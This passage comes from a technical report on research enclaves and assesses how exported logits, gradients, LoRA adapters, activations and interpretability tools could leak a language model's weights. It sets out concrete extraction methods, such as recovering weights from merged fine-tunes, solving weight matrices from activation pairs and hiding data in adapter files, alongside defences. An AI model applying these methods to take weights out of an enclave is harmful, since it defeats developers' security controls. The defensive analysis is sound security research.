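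Rounding offers limited protection. Developers often round weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory, but Carlini and colleagues found the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily after doing this. A developer could instead round the logits as they leave the enclave. Suppose the logits range from −20 to 20, and a researcher is comparing a model's logits for "yes" and "no". If the logit for "yes" is exactly 1 higher before rounding, the true probability of "yes", counting only these two answers, is 73.1 per cent.

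| Bits per logit | Gap between possible values | Export needed to find the width | Probability of "yes" after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0006 | 134 MB | 73.1% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 67 MB | 71.9% or 74.9% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 34 MB | 50% or 92.4% |

The researcher gets one of the two figures, depending on where the logits fall between the permitted values. At 8 bits the errors nearly cancel over many such questions, and the average is still 73.1 per cent. At 4 bits the average is about 67 per cent, so even a very large test would give the wrong answer.

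Experiments with noise suggest how much rounding would be needed to hide a model's width. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) added a fixed amount to a random half of the logits of Mistral-7B, a public model. The width was still obvious when they added 0.1, faintly visible at 0.5, and no longer visible at 1.0. The typical error from rounding to 8 bits is about the same as from their noise of 0.1, and the error from rounding to 4 bits is larger than from their noise of 1.0. If the example model behaves similarly, rounding to 8 bits would leave the width visible and rounding to 4 bits would hide it. Rounding errors are not random, so a developer would have to test this on its own model.

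Rounding to 8 bits could help an attacker. It probably leaves the width visible, and it shrinks the export from 134 MB to 67 MB, which fits within the 100 MB project budget. Rounding saves bandwidth for honest researchers, but a developer should not count it as protection.

Adding noise deliberately gives the developer more control. The noise must be the same each time a user repeats a prompt, or the user can average it away. Boyle and colleagues found that noise that changed with every query began to fail after about 40 repetitions, so they instead generated the noise from the model's hidden vector and a secret key.

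Noise strong enough to defeat the attacks also affects the model's answers. Adding noise of 1.0 to a quarter of the logits stopped the attacks but reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 57.8 to 54.6 per cent. A more elaborate method, which reshapes the logits before adding noise, kept accuracy at 56.6 per cent and withstood every attack tested. It mostly preserved the order of the most likely tokens but moved about half of the total probability to different tokens. A researcher could still use the altered scores to identify the model's top answer, but a Brier score calculated from them would be meaningless.

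The developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by adding noise only to the exported file, which leaves the model's answers and any score calculated inside the enclave unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues also describe a decoy in which the developer adds extra dimensions to the last layer and fills them with small random numbers. This hardly affects the model's predictions, but in their test it made GPT-2 Small appear to be 1,024 dimensions wide.

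### Beyond the last layer

An outsider who has *WG* could try to learn more about *G*. Most models scale every hidden vector to about the same length just before the last layer, so the vectors lie on a sphere and the logits on a stretched and rotated version of it. Measuring that shape precisely would reveal the stretching and leave only the rotation unknown.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with 1 million weights. For a model with almost the same dimensions as the example model, they estimated that it would take about 33.6 million lists of logits, costing some $16 million at September 2025 prices. By their rough extrapolation, the calculation would then run for thousands of years. The lists exported from an enclave would total about 550 GB, even with only 8,192 logits in each, which is nearly four times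 the size of the whole model.

The earlier layers are harder still to recover, because each includes steps other than simple multiplication. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies how to recover the weights of attention, but in a simplified setting that, according to the paper, has no immediate implications.

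*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) is more relevant to enclaves. It recovers much of the structure of a feed-forward block, a component of every transformer layer, and uses it to build a close working replacement. The attacker has to choose the block's inputs and read its raw outputs. No ordinary text service allows that, but an enclave interface could come close if it allowed both steering and raw activation capture. Access to gradients could make recovery even easier.

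A full set of logits can also help someone copy what a model does without learning its weights. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proved that an efficient algorithm can learn a model's behaviour from its logits if the logits follow a simple enough pattern across many texts. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) found that real models roughly follow such a pattern. A model learned this way would be much like a distilled copy.

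Published attacks on the outputs of large language models have recovered at most the architecture and the last layer. A developer therefore has good reason to refuse bulk exports of full logits, but little reason to stop a researcher from exporting the scores for a few chosen tokens.

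## How much gradients and fine-tuned adapters reveal

A logit describes what a model does with one input. A gradient also describes how the result would change if the input or the weights changed slightly, so one gradient can reveal much more than one logit. Gradients with respect to the input reveal different secrets from gradients with respect to the weights. Evaluators use the first type to find which words in a prompt mattered. The second type drives fine-tuning, which usually produces an adapter.

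### Two gradients of the same layer

A linear layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix *W* to give *y* = *Wx*. Later layers turn *y* into a score *s*, such as a logit or a training loss. For each number in *y*, the error signal *d* lists how much *s* would change if that number alone rose slightly.

If the input changes by a small amount *δ*, then *y* changes by *Wδ* and the score changes by *d*·*Wδ*, which equals (*W*ᵀ*d*)·*δ*. (*W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped.) The gradient with respect to the input is therefore

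∂*s*/∂*x* = *W*ᵀ*d*.

If the weight in row *i* and column *j* rises slightly instead, it affects only the *i*th number in *y*, in proportion to *xⱼ*. The score then changes in proportion to *dᵢxⱼ*. The gradient with respect to the weights is the grid of all these products:

∂*s*/∂*W* = *dx*ᵀ.

Suppose *W* has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), the input *x* is (1, 4) and the error signal is (1, −1). The input gradient is the first row minus the second, (2, −2). The weight gradient has the rows (1, 4) and (−1, −4), which are *x* and −*x*. So an input gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of *W*, whereas a weight gradient exposes the layer's input and error signal but no entry of *W*.

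A researcher who can choose the score can also choose *d*. If the score is the first number in *y*, then *d* is (1, 0) and the input gradient is the first row of *W*. This matters most at the last layer, where logits alone reveal the matrix only in combination with another, unknown matrix. The gradient of a token's logit with respect to the final hidden vector is exactly that token's row of the matrix, so an attacker could collect the whole matrix one 16 KB row at a time. A developer can prevent this by offering gradients only with respect to the prompt, where the effects of all 80 layers are mixed.

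Even a single gradient of that kind gives away the model's width, because it contains one number per dimension for each token.

Weight gradients are large but repetitive. For one token and one square matrix of the example model, the gradient file is 134 MB, but it is the product of *d* and *x*, which together contain only 16,384 numbers, or 32 KB. Processing more tokens adds more of these products together. Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) note in *MineGrad* that the rank of the sum, the number of independent columns, cannot exceed the number of tokens. The main risk to the weights comes from the inputs that gradients expose, because pairs of activations from neighbouring layers can help reveal the weights between them.

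Weight gradients can also reveal the text that produced them. Sami and colleagues describe an earlier attack, DAGER, which tries every token in the vocabulary at every position and keeps those that fit the gradient. In an enclave, the text behind the gradients usually belongs to the evaluator, so sending weight gradients to the developer could expose the secret test questions that a double-blind evaluation is supposed to protect.

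### Rebuilding small networks from input gradients

The simplest model to steal is a linear one, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. Its gradient is *w* for every input, so a single gradient is the entire model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) start from this example in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* and extend it to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units:

*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢ* max(*Aᵢ*·*x*, 0).

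Each unit adds *wᵢAᵢ* to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off. In a network with two units whose contributions are (2, 1) and (0, 3), the gradient is (2, 4) where both are on. If the attacker moves the input a little and the gradient becomes (2, 1), the second unit has switched off, and the difference between the two gradients, (0, 3), is its contribution.

The attack moves along a random line and uses binary search to find each point where the gradient changes. This reveals each hidden unit's contribution except for its sign, which the attacker works out from 2*h* ordinary answers, where *h* is the number of hidden units. The copy gives the same answers as the original, and the attack needs about *h* log *h* gradient queries. With only ordinary answers, an attacker would need at least about *h* times the input dimension, so gradients reduce the number of queries by a factor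 of roughly the input dimension.

Gradients save far fewer bytes than queries, because each gradient contains one number for every input value. In one of Milli and colleagues' experiments, a copy of a small digit-recognition network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. The images had 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while a thousand answers that each give a probability for all ten digits would contain 10,000. A query budget that counts a gradient as one request would therefore be far too loose, but a budget counted in bits would need no adjustment.

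Gradients helped less with larger networks. For two deeper image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18, they cut the number of queries to about a tenth. They helped very little when the attacker tried to copy VGG11 using a ResNet-18 network.

In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, including gradients. In one, an attacker without any training images built an 81 per cent accurate copy of an image classifier. This took 2.5 million queries with gradients, instead of 20 million without. At 2 bytes per number, those gradients would take up about 15 GB, far more than the classifier. That might not matter to an attacker on the open internet, but a researcher whose project can export only 100 MB could not take them out of the enclave.

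### What is known about transformers

Milli and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over directly to language models. It requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so there cannot be more hidden units than inputs. The feed-forward blocks in a transformer usually have several times as many hidden units as inputs. They also tend to use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their units don't switch on and off at a sharp boundary.

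Newer attacks get around some of these obstacles. For ReLU networks, *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses the gradients of all the outputs at once. When a unit switches on or off, the change in these gradients reveals the unit's own weights and some information about later layers. For smooth networks, *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* uses how a gradient changes between inputs. In tests on small image models, the attack recovered the directions of the hidden units' weights with an average similarity above 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the original block with the attack's copy left more than 92 per cent of the model's classifications unchanged.

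That attack had no access to gradients, so it used 8,193 outputs of the block to estimate how the gradients change. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the block's input width, so the example model would require about 134 million. With exact gradients, an attacker would need only about 8,200 gradients to measure how the gradient of one combination of outputs changes in every direction. The published attack used 16 such combinations, which would require about 131,000 gradients, or 2.1 GB. That is larger than a whole layer of the example model, and a block of that size might need more than 16 combinations.

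*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* proves that ordinary outputs are enough to recover the weights of a simplified model with a single attention head, the unit that decides how strongly tokens influence one another. With several heads, as in most language models, different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour, so no number of queries can identify the originals. This gives a developer little protection, because a thief could use any weights that produce the same behaviour.

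Published research therefore gives developers more reason to worry about gradients from a single block than about gradients from a complete language model, but there is little evidence on complete models. Oksuz and colleagues found few mature attacks on explanations of text or language models, and most of the studies they reviewed dealt with images or tables of data. Combining steering with access to gradients inside the model would come close to the single-block setting, as would combining steering with raw activation capture, but gradients for ordinary prompts would not.

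### What an adapter contains

In symbols, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) turns a matrix *W* into

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are the two thin matrices, with 16 columns and 16 rows respectively in a rank-16 adapter. (Many programs also multiply *BA* by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.)

Suppose a developer says it has removed dangerous virology knowledge from its model. An evaluator trains an adapter on a few hundred virology questions to see whether the knowledge comes back. She could then export the adapter, the merged weights *W*′, or only the adapted model's test results. The table assumes she adapts four square matrices in each of the 80 layers.

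| Export | Size | Does it contain *W*? | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter alone | 168 MB | No, if training started in the usual way | Study it, but not run it without the base model |
| Merged weights | 140 GB | Yes, slightly altered | Run and retrain the whole model |
| Results from an adapter kept inside | 1 MB for 1,000 answers | No | Read and analyse the answers |

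The first training step shows why *W* is absent from the adapter. According to *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), training typically begins with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so that the adapter initially changes nothing. Let *G* be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the full matrix. The gradients for the two small matrices are

∂*s*/∂*B* = *GA*ᵀ and ∂*s*/∂*A* = *B*ᵀ*G*.

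Because *B* is zero, so is the gradient for *A*, as *ConsNoTrainLoRA* (2025) points out. After one step of ordinary gradient descent with step size *η*, *A* is the same as before and

*B* = −*ηGA*ᵀ.

*B* is now a compressed gradient, with 16 columns instead of the 8,192 in *G*. If the training text had only one token, *G* would equal *dx*ᵀ, and *B* would equal −*ηd*(*Ax*)ᵀ. The file would then reveal *d* up to its scale, but only 16 weighted sums of the 8,192 numbers in *x*. *W* influences the file through *d* and *x*, but the file contains none of *W*'s entries.

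Later steps add more compressed gradients. *A* also starts to change, but *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that treating *A* as fixed is still a close approximation when training steps are small. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) likewise describes all of LoRA training as gradient compression. Common training programs rescale each gradient before using it, which changes the numbers in *B* but doesn't put *W* into it.

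An adapter's dimensions also reveal the model's width, and a file that covers every layer reveals the number of layers. Adapters contain clues about their training data too. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) showed that an image model's adapter can reveal how many images it was trained on. For sets of one to six images, the estimates were off by an average of 0.36 images. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to predict what an adapter does and how well it performs without running the base model. These clues endanger the virology evaluator's test materials more than the developer's weights.

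A dishonest developer could make the leak worse by tampering with the base model. The method in *MineGrad* alters the model so that each column of *B* captures the token at a different position in the training text. DAGER works on a LoRA adapter only if the text has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, but Sami and colleagues got past this limit by combining adapters from several layers. They designed their attack for a server that collects gradients from its users' devices. An enclave could face the same problem if the developer supplied the model and also received gradients from the evaluator's fine-tuning. To protect her training text, the evaluator should check that the model's hash matches the public version's and keep those gradients from the developer.

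### Recovering the original from merged weights

Exporting one file with a fine-tuned adapter merged into the model's weights already amounts to losing the weights, but exporting several can reveal even more. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that an attacker can use several such files to remove the fine-tuning and reconstruct the original weights almost perfectly. A company that applied its safety training with LoRA and released several merged versions might therefore have exposed the model as it was before safety training.

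In their setting, the attacker has several models fine-tuned from the same original but has neither the original nor the separate adapters. Each merged matrix equals the shared original plus a different low-rank correction. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Average the merged matrices to get a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract the guess from each merged matrix and keep only the strongest components of the difference, up to the adapter's rank. This is an estimate of that model's correction.
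3. Subtract each estimated correction from its merged matrix and average the results to get a better guess.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops improving.

The method was faster and more accurate when it estimated only the strongest component at first and gradually added the others. The attacker doesn't need to know the rank of the corrections in advance. Subtracting one merged matrix from another cancels the original, and the attacker can infer the corrections' rank from the rank of the difference. But two merged models would not be enough for the attack, because that difference can be divided into two corrections in many ways.

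The table gives the number of merged models in each test and the typical error per weight, converted from the average errors that Horwitz and colleagues report.

| Original model | Merged models used | Error of one merged model | Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on example conversations | 12 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
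| Mistral-7B, also tuned on preferences | 8 | 0.00001 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The merged Stable Diffusion models were made from adapters that hobbyists had shared on a public website. Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary desktop graphics cards. Recovery was harder at higher ranks, and for ViT it was much less accurate at rank 32 than at rank 8. Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence, but they hoped that a future training method might force attackers to collect an impractical number of models.

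The attack doesn't work on adapters exported alone. It depends on every file containing the same *W*, which the attacker separates from the corrections. A standalone adapter contains only the correction, so someone with a thousand of them could calculate every correction exactly but would have no file containing *W* to subtract them from.

However, someone who has both an adapter and the corresponding merged matrix can recover the original weight matrix, since *W* = *W*′ − *BA*. A developer that allows adapters to leave should therefore refuse to export merged matrices, even for a single layer.

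### Checking where an adapter came from

As with probes, a dishonest researcher could fill an adapter with entries copied from *W*, and it would pass a format check. The file's size still limits how much it can leak, since the 168 MB adapter in the example can hold only 84 million 2-byte weights, or 0.12 per cent of the model. But if the researcher could compress the whole model to 10 GB, as in the 14-fold case discussed earlier, 60 such files could carry it.

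An honest researcher might also export part of *W* by accident. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* describes two methods, PiSSA and OLoRA, that build the starting adapter from *W* instead of from random numbers and zeros. PiSSA uses the strongest components, so at rank 16 the file would start out containing the top 16 of *W*'s 8,192 components. Other methods build the starting adapter from activations. A reviewer who approves "a LoRA adapter" without asking how the researcher initialized it could release an adapter built by any of these methods.

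The best check is to have the enclave train the adapter and write the finished file straight to the export queue, so nobody can edit it. The approved code should fix the rank and require the usual random initialization. A researcher who needs PiSSA could keep that adapter inside the enclave and export only its results.

An adapter file can still hide data because many pairs of matrices have the same product. Multiplying *B* by an invertible 16-by-16 matrix and *A* by its inverse can change every number in the file without changing the adapter's behaviour. A cheat could hide about 500 bytes per adapted matrix this way, or 164 KB in the example. Han and colleagues convert all equivalent pairs to one standard form so that their program can compare adapters. An enclave could do the same before export to prevent data from being hidden this way.

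### The cost of each safeguard

Keeping adapters inside the enclave is the safest option and usually has few drawbacks. The virology adapter is no use to outsiders without the base model, so the evaluator loses little by exporting only the adapted model's answers and scores. Outsiders could not study the adapter's weights, for instance to find out which layers changed most, but the enclave could calculate most such statistics and release them. It would also have to store the adapter long enough for an approved colleague to test it.

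Alternatively, the enclave can keep only the approved code, data and random seed, and retrain the adapter when somebody wants to check the result. Retraining with a different seed also tests whether the finding holds up. However, every check requires more computing time and a place in the enclave. The retrained adapter may also differ slightly from the original because of rounding, so the reviewer should compare the two adapters' results as well as their files.

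Limiting the rank makes each exported adapter smaller. Sami and colleagues give the usual range as 1 to 64. For the adapter in the example, the sizes would be:

| Rank | Size of one adapter | Adapters within a 100 MB budget | Adapters needed to carry a 10 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 MB | 9 | 954 |
| 8 | 84 MB | 1 | 120 |
| 16 | 168 MB | 0 | 60 |
| 64 | 671 MB | 0 | 15 |

A rank limit meant for exports could weaken the research if it also applied inside the enclave. *LoRA-GA²* explains that a small rank is enough for layers where the useful changes point in a few directions, but that other layers need a higher one. If a rank-1 adapter failed to restore the virology knowledge, the evaluator could not tell whether the developer had removed the knowledge or the adapter was too small to bring it back. She should be free to use any rank inside the enclave, and the limit should apply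 only to files that leave. As with other exports, the developer has to limit the total number of adapters across all projects.

Clipping and noise are common ways to protect gradients, but they are better suited to protecting training data than model weights. Clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length without changing its direction. A clipped gradient of a linear model therefore still gives every weight relative to the others, and one ordinary answer from the model can supply the missing scale. Combined with noise during training, clipping can provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a model reveals about any single training record. Oksuz and colleagues stress that an attacker can still copy a model trained this way.

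*LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) argues that LoRA has a similar effect without added noise, because compressing a gradient with a random matrix *A* distorts it much as noise would. This may help an evaluator who wants to hide her training examples. It doesn't make input gradients any safer for a developer to let out, because they aren't compressed this way when the evaluator is only running the model.

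Noise and smoothing have protected the model itself poorly in tests. Milli and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an input, made practically no difference to their attack. In another study reviewed by Oksuz and colleagues, altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the stolen copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* found that rounding or adding noise to a block's outputs greatly weakened the attack until the attacker took larger steps between inputs, which brought the average similarity back up to about 0.91. Stronger noise might work, but it would also make the gradients less useful for finding the words that triggered a behaviour.

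The enclave can better protect input gradients by exporting only the importance scores calculated from them. It can use exact gradients to compute these scores, so the evaluator doesn't have to accept noisy results. If she also needs some complete gradients, the developer can restrict them to approved prompts and scores, refuse gradients taken inside the model, and count every byte against her project's budget.

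## How much activations, probes and interpretability tools reveal

Interpretability researchers usually leave a model's weights unchanged. They record its activations while it processes text, then use the recordings to train probes, dictionaries and other tools. The table lists what they might want to export from the example model, roughly from least to most revealing. Raw activations come last because an outsider with enough of them could build everything else in the table.

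| Export | Size | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| A probe's accuracy on 1,000 sentences | 10 bits | How clearly one idea stands out inside the model |
| The probe itself | 16 KB | One direction in one layer's activations |
| A steering vector | 16 KB | A direction that changes the model's behaviour |
| Descriptions of 131,072 features, 20 tokens each | 5.6 MB | A list, in words, of what the model represents |
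| A sparse autoencoder for one layer | 4.3 GB | The directions that correspond to those descriptions |
| A transcoder for one layer | 4.3 GB | A working stand-in for part of the layer |
| One layer's activations on 10,000 tokens | 164 MB | The layer's internal state at every token |

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover a language model's weights from probes, steering vectors, sparse autoencoders or transcoders, so developers have to judge the risk from the mathematics of each export and from experiments on related questions.

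### Probes and steering vectors

A single accuracy figure reveals almost nothing, but a chart of accuracy by layer can reveal the model's depth. If the researcher studying evaluation awareness trained a probe at every layer of the example model and plotted the results, the chart would have 80 points. She could avoid revealing the depth by testing only a few layers and describing their positions as percentages of it. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) chooses some layers this way, at 25, 50, 65 and 85 per cent, although the depth of the Gemma models it studies is public.

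Exporting the probe's score for every sentence is riskier than exporting its accuracy, because the scores can serve as training data. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports that labels from probes on a large model's activations improved the training of a smaller one. A million scores would take only 2 MB. The method works only for classification tasks and needs correct answers to train the probe, so it would help someone copy a narrow skill, not the whole model.

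The probe itself is a list of 8,192 numbers, *w*, which gives an activation *a* the score *w*·*a* + *b*. Its length reveals the model's width. It is otherwise of little use to outsiders, because they have no activations to apply it to and it would not work on another model, whose activations use different directions. By the counting rule, it can contain no more information than 8,192 weights, about one ten-millionth of the model.

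A steering vector is usually the difference between two average activations, so it is the same size as one activation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) gives the example of vectors that make a model more cautious or fairer. A vector could also make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Customers of a closed model can't add anything to its activations, so a leaked vector would mainly help someone with steering access to the enclave, or someone who later stole the weights.

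### Descriptions of features

A feature is a direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers work out what it represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. One feature in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) responds to online scams and fraudulent emails. McDougall and colleagues automate this with a language model, which reads passages that do and don't activate a feature and writes an explanation. The model must then use the explanation to pick out the activating passages from a shuffled list.

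A sceptic of the descriptions would also want the passages. Twenty passages of 50 tokens for each of 131,072 features would take up 279 MB. If the passages are already public, the researcher can export references to them instead, which can make the file much smaller. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) illustrates features of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with passages from public datasets. Readers learn how strongly each feature activates on these passages but get no private text.

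Descriptions can still reveal secrets about how a developer trained its model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts written in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using the tool mentioned earlier that translates activations into sentences. The sentences suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An outside researcher who exported those sentences would have revealed a flaw in the company's training data in less than a kilobyte of text.

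The tool has two models. One writes a text explanation of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. Someone with the second model could therefore turn a short explanation back into a rough copy of a 16 KB activation.

Exporting the tool would be far worse than exporting its explanations. Both of its models start as copies of the model under study, although the second includes only the layers up to the one researchers want to explain. For the example model, the first alone would be 140 GB of slightly altered weights. A developer that approves an interpretability tool for export without asking how the researcher built it could give away the whole model.

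### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of feature strengths, *f*, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

*f* = *σ*(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

The function *σ* sets weak values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. There are 131,072 features, 16 for each of the example model's 8,192 dimensions, so each of the two matrices contains about 1.07 billion numbers. Together the matrices take up the 4.3 GB in the table, and the remaining numbers add less than 1 MB. A set for all 80 layers would take up 344 GB, about two and a half times the size of the model.

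A sparse autoencoder takes in one of the model's activations and returns approximately the same activation, so an outsider who has only the autoencoder cannot use it to answer questions. The main danger of exporting one is that the file is large enough for a dishonest researcher to hide stolen weights in it.

A dictionary also makes later exports more revealing. Suppose 100 features are active at a token. Identifying each feature takes 17 bits and recording its strength takes another 16, or about 410 bytes in total. An outsider with the dictionary could rebuild an approximate activation from those 410 bytes, whereas the original takes 16 KB. A 100 MB project budget that covers 6,100 raw activations would then cover about 240,000 approximate ones. A developer that releases a dictionary should therefore reconsider any limits it set in tokens.

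Most researchers could export only the features they discuss. Each feature consists of one row of the first matrix and one column of the second, which total 32 KB. Fifty features would therefore take 1.6 MB. A critic could check whether those features mean what the researcher thinks they mean, but could not search the rest of the dictionary for a better explanation.

Training has to happen inside the enclave in any case, because the activations it uses are too large to export. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost of training a related tool on 1 billion tokens for a small open model. For the example model, one layer's activations on that many tokens would take up 16 TB, more than 100 times the size of its weights.

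Some dictionaries describe a model's weights instead of its activations. *Sparse Readout Prism*, a collection of these dictionaries for open models, breaks down the output matrix. When its makers replaced the matrix with a version rebuilt from the dictionary, models with 7 or 8 billion weights chose the same top token as before about 70 to 76 per cent of the time. Exporting such a dictionary from an enclave would export an approximate copy of some of the weights, so reviewers should ask whether a researcher trained a dictionary on weights or activations.

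### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input. The feed-forward block is the part of each layer that processes tokens one at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for language models in 2024 because feed-forward blocks are hard to interpret. Training minimises the squared difference |*y* − *ŷ*|² between the block's real output *y* and the transcoder's output *ŷ*, while keeping few features active. The trained transcoder is a substitute for part of the model's computation.

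Ameisen and colleagues tested how far this substitution can go. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. They then built what they call a replacement model, using the transcoder in place of all the feed-forward blocks and keeping the original attention layers. For a small research model with 18 layers, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, because they left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80 per cent confidence.

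A full set of transcoders is therefore a partial functional copy of the model. It approximates the feed-forward blocks, which usually contain most of a model's weights, but includes none of the original weights. An outsider would still need the attention layers and the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. The transcoders also make errors, which accumulate from layer to layer. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the best one on the small model.

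Ameisen and colleagues can make a replacement model match the original exactly on a single prompt by adding back the errors and holding the attention patterns fixed. This is of little use to a thief, because both corrections come from running the original model on that prompt.

A volume limit works well against large transcoders but less well against small ones. The sizes below are for all 80 layers of the example model.

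| Set of transcoders | Size | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| One per layer, 16,384 features each | 43 GB | 0.3 times |
| One per layer, 131,072 features each | 344 GB | 2.5 times |
| Cross-layer, 131,072 features per layer | 7.1 TB | 51 times |

The cross-layer version is so large because each feature needs a separate output vector for every layer it can affect. The smallest set is less than a third of the model's size, but it would probably be a worse copy. A thief might repair it with further training, as is possible with heavily compressed weights.

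The Jacobian lens, a tool that Anthropic introduced in 2026, also summarises a model's computation. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses for open models, stores one square matrix per layer. Each records how small changes at that layer affect the final activations, averaged over many prompts. For the example model, each matrix would be 134 MB and the full set 10.7 GB. An outsider who compared the matrices for neighbouring layers could estimate the average linear effect of the layer between them. Exporting a lens therefore calls for the same caution as exporting gradients taken inside the model.

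A researcher who wants to explain one answer can export an attribution graph instead of the tool that produced it. The graph shows which features influenced one another and how strongly. Ameisen and colleagues prune the less important parts of their graphs, which often still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. A graph with 20,000 connections would take up 160 KB at 8 bytes each. The connection strengths depend partly on the original attention weights, but 20,000 numbers can't determine even one weight matrix with 67 million entries.

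### Solving for a weight matrix

Raw activations pose the most direct threat to the weights when they come from both sides of a linear layer. Suppose the layer turns each input *x* into *y* = *Wx*. A thief collects 8,192 inputs, places them side by side as the columns of a matrix *X*, and does the same with the outputs to form *Y*. Then

*Y* = *WX*, so *W* = *YX*⁻¹.

This works if none of the inputs is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose a two-dimensional layer maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 3) and (1, 2) to (4, 6). The inputs differ by (0, 1), so the difference between the outputs, (1, 3), is the second column of *W*. Subtracting it from (3, 3) leaves the first column, (2, 0).

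For the example model, 8,192 tokens is about 16 pages of text, less than the researcher used to train her probe. But the inputs and outputs take up 134 MB each, so the thief has to export 268 MB to obtain a 134 MB matrix, twice as much as copying it directly would take. A byte cap therefore limits this attack at least as tightly as it limits ordinary theft. As with a file of logits, though, the export looks like normal research data.

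The thief's needs change with what the export contains:

| What leaves the enclave | Size | What the thief can find |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 268 MB | The whole matrix |
| Outputs, for inputs the thief chose | 134 MB | The whole matrix |
| Outputs, for unknown inputs | 134 MB | Nothing definite about a square matrix |
| Inputs only | 134 MB | Nothing directly |
| Inputs, and outputs after a ReLU | about 537 MB | The whole matrix |

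If the thief doesn't know the inputs, every invertible matrix *W* fits the outputs equally well, because for each *W* some set of inputs would produce them. The last row assumes that each output is positive half the time before the ReLU. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the thief needs about twice as many pairs.

Averaging activations doesn't protect a linear layer's weight matrix, because the layer turns the average of its inputs into the average of its outputs. Steering vectors from both sides of the layer are therefore as useful to a thief as single activations.

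Rounding makes the attack harder when the inputs are nearly the same. If the two inputs in the small example were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), the thief would have to divide the difference between the outputs by 0.01, so a rounding error of 0.01 in one output would become an error of 1 in a weight. More pairs would reduce the error but use more bytes. Some directions may hardly appear in natural text, and the thief would learn little about the weights that act on them, though those weights would also matter less to a working copy.

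A complete layer is much harder to solve than a single matrix because it includes nonlinear steps. Each layer of the example model has about 875 million weights, and recording one token's activations before and after the layer gives 8,192 equations. The thief would need at least 107,000 tokens to have as many equations as unknowns, and no published method can solve such equations for a large language model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, reports that one attack on a ReLU network with 210 weights needed about 312 queries per weight, whereas each input-output pair for a single matrix determines 8,192 weights on average.

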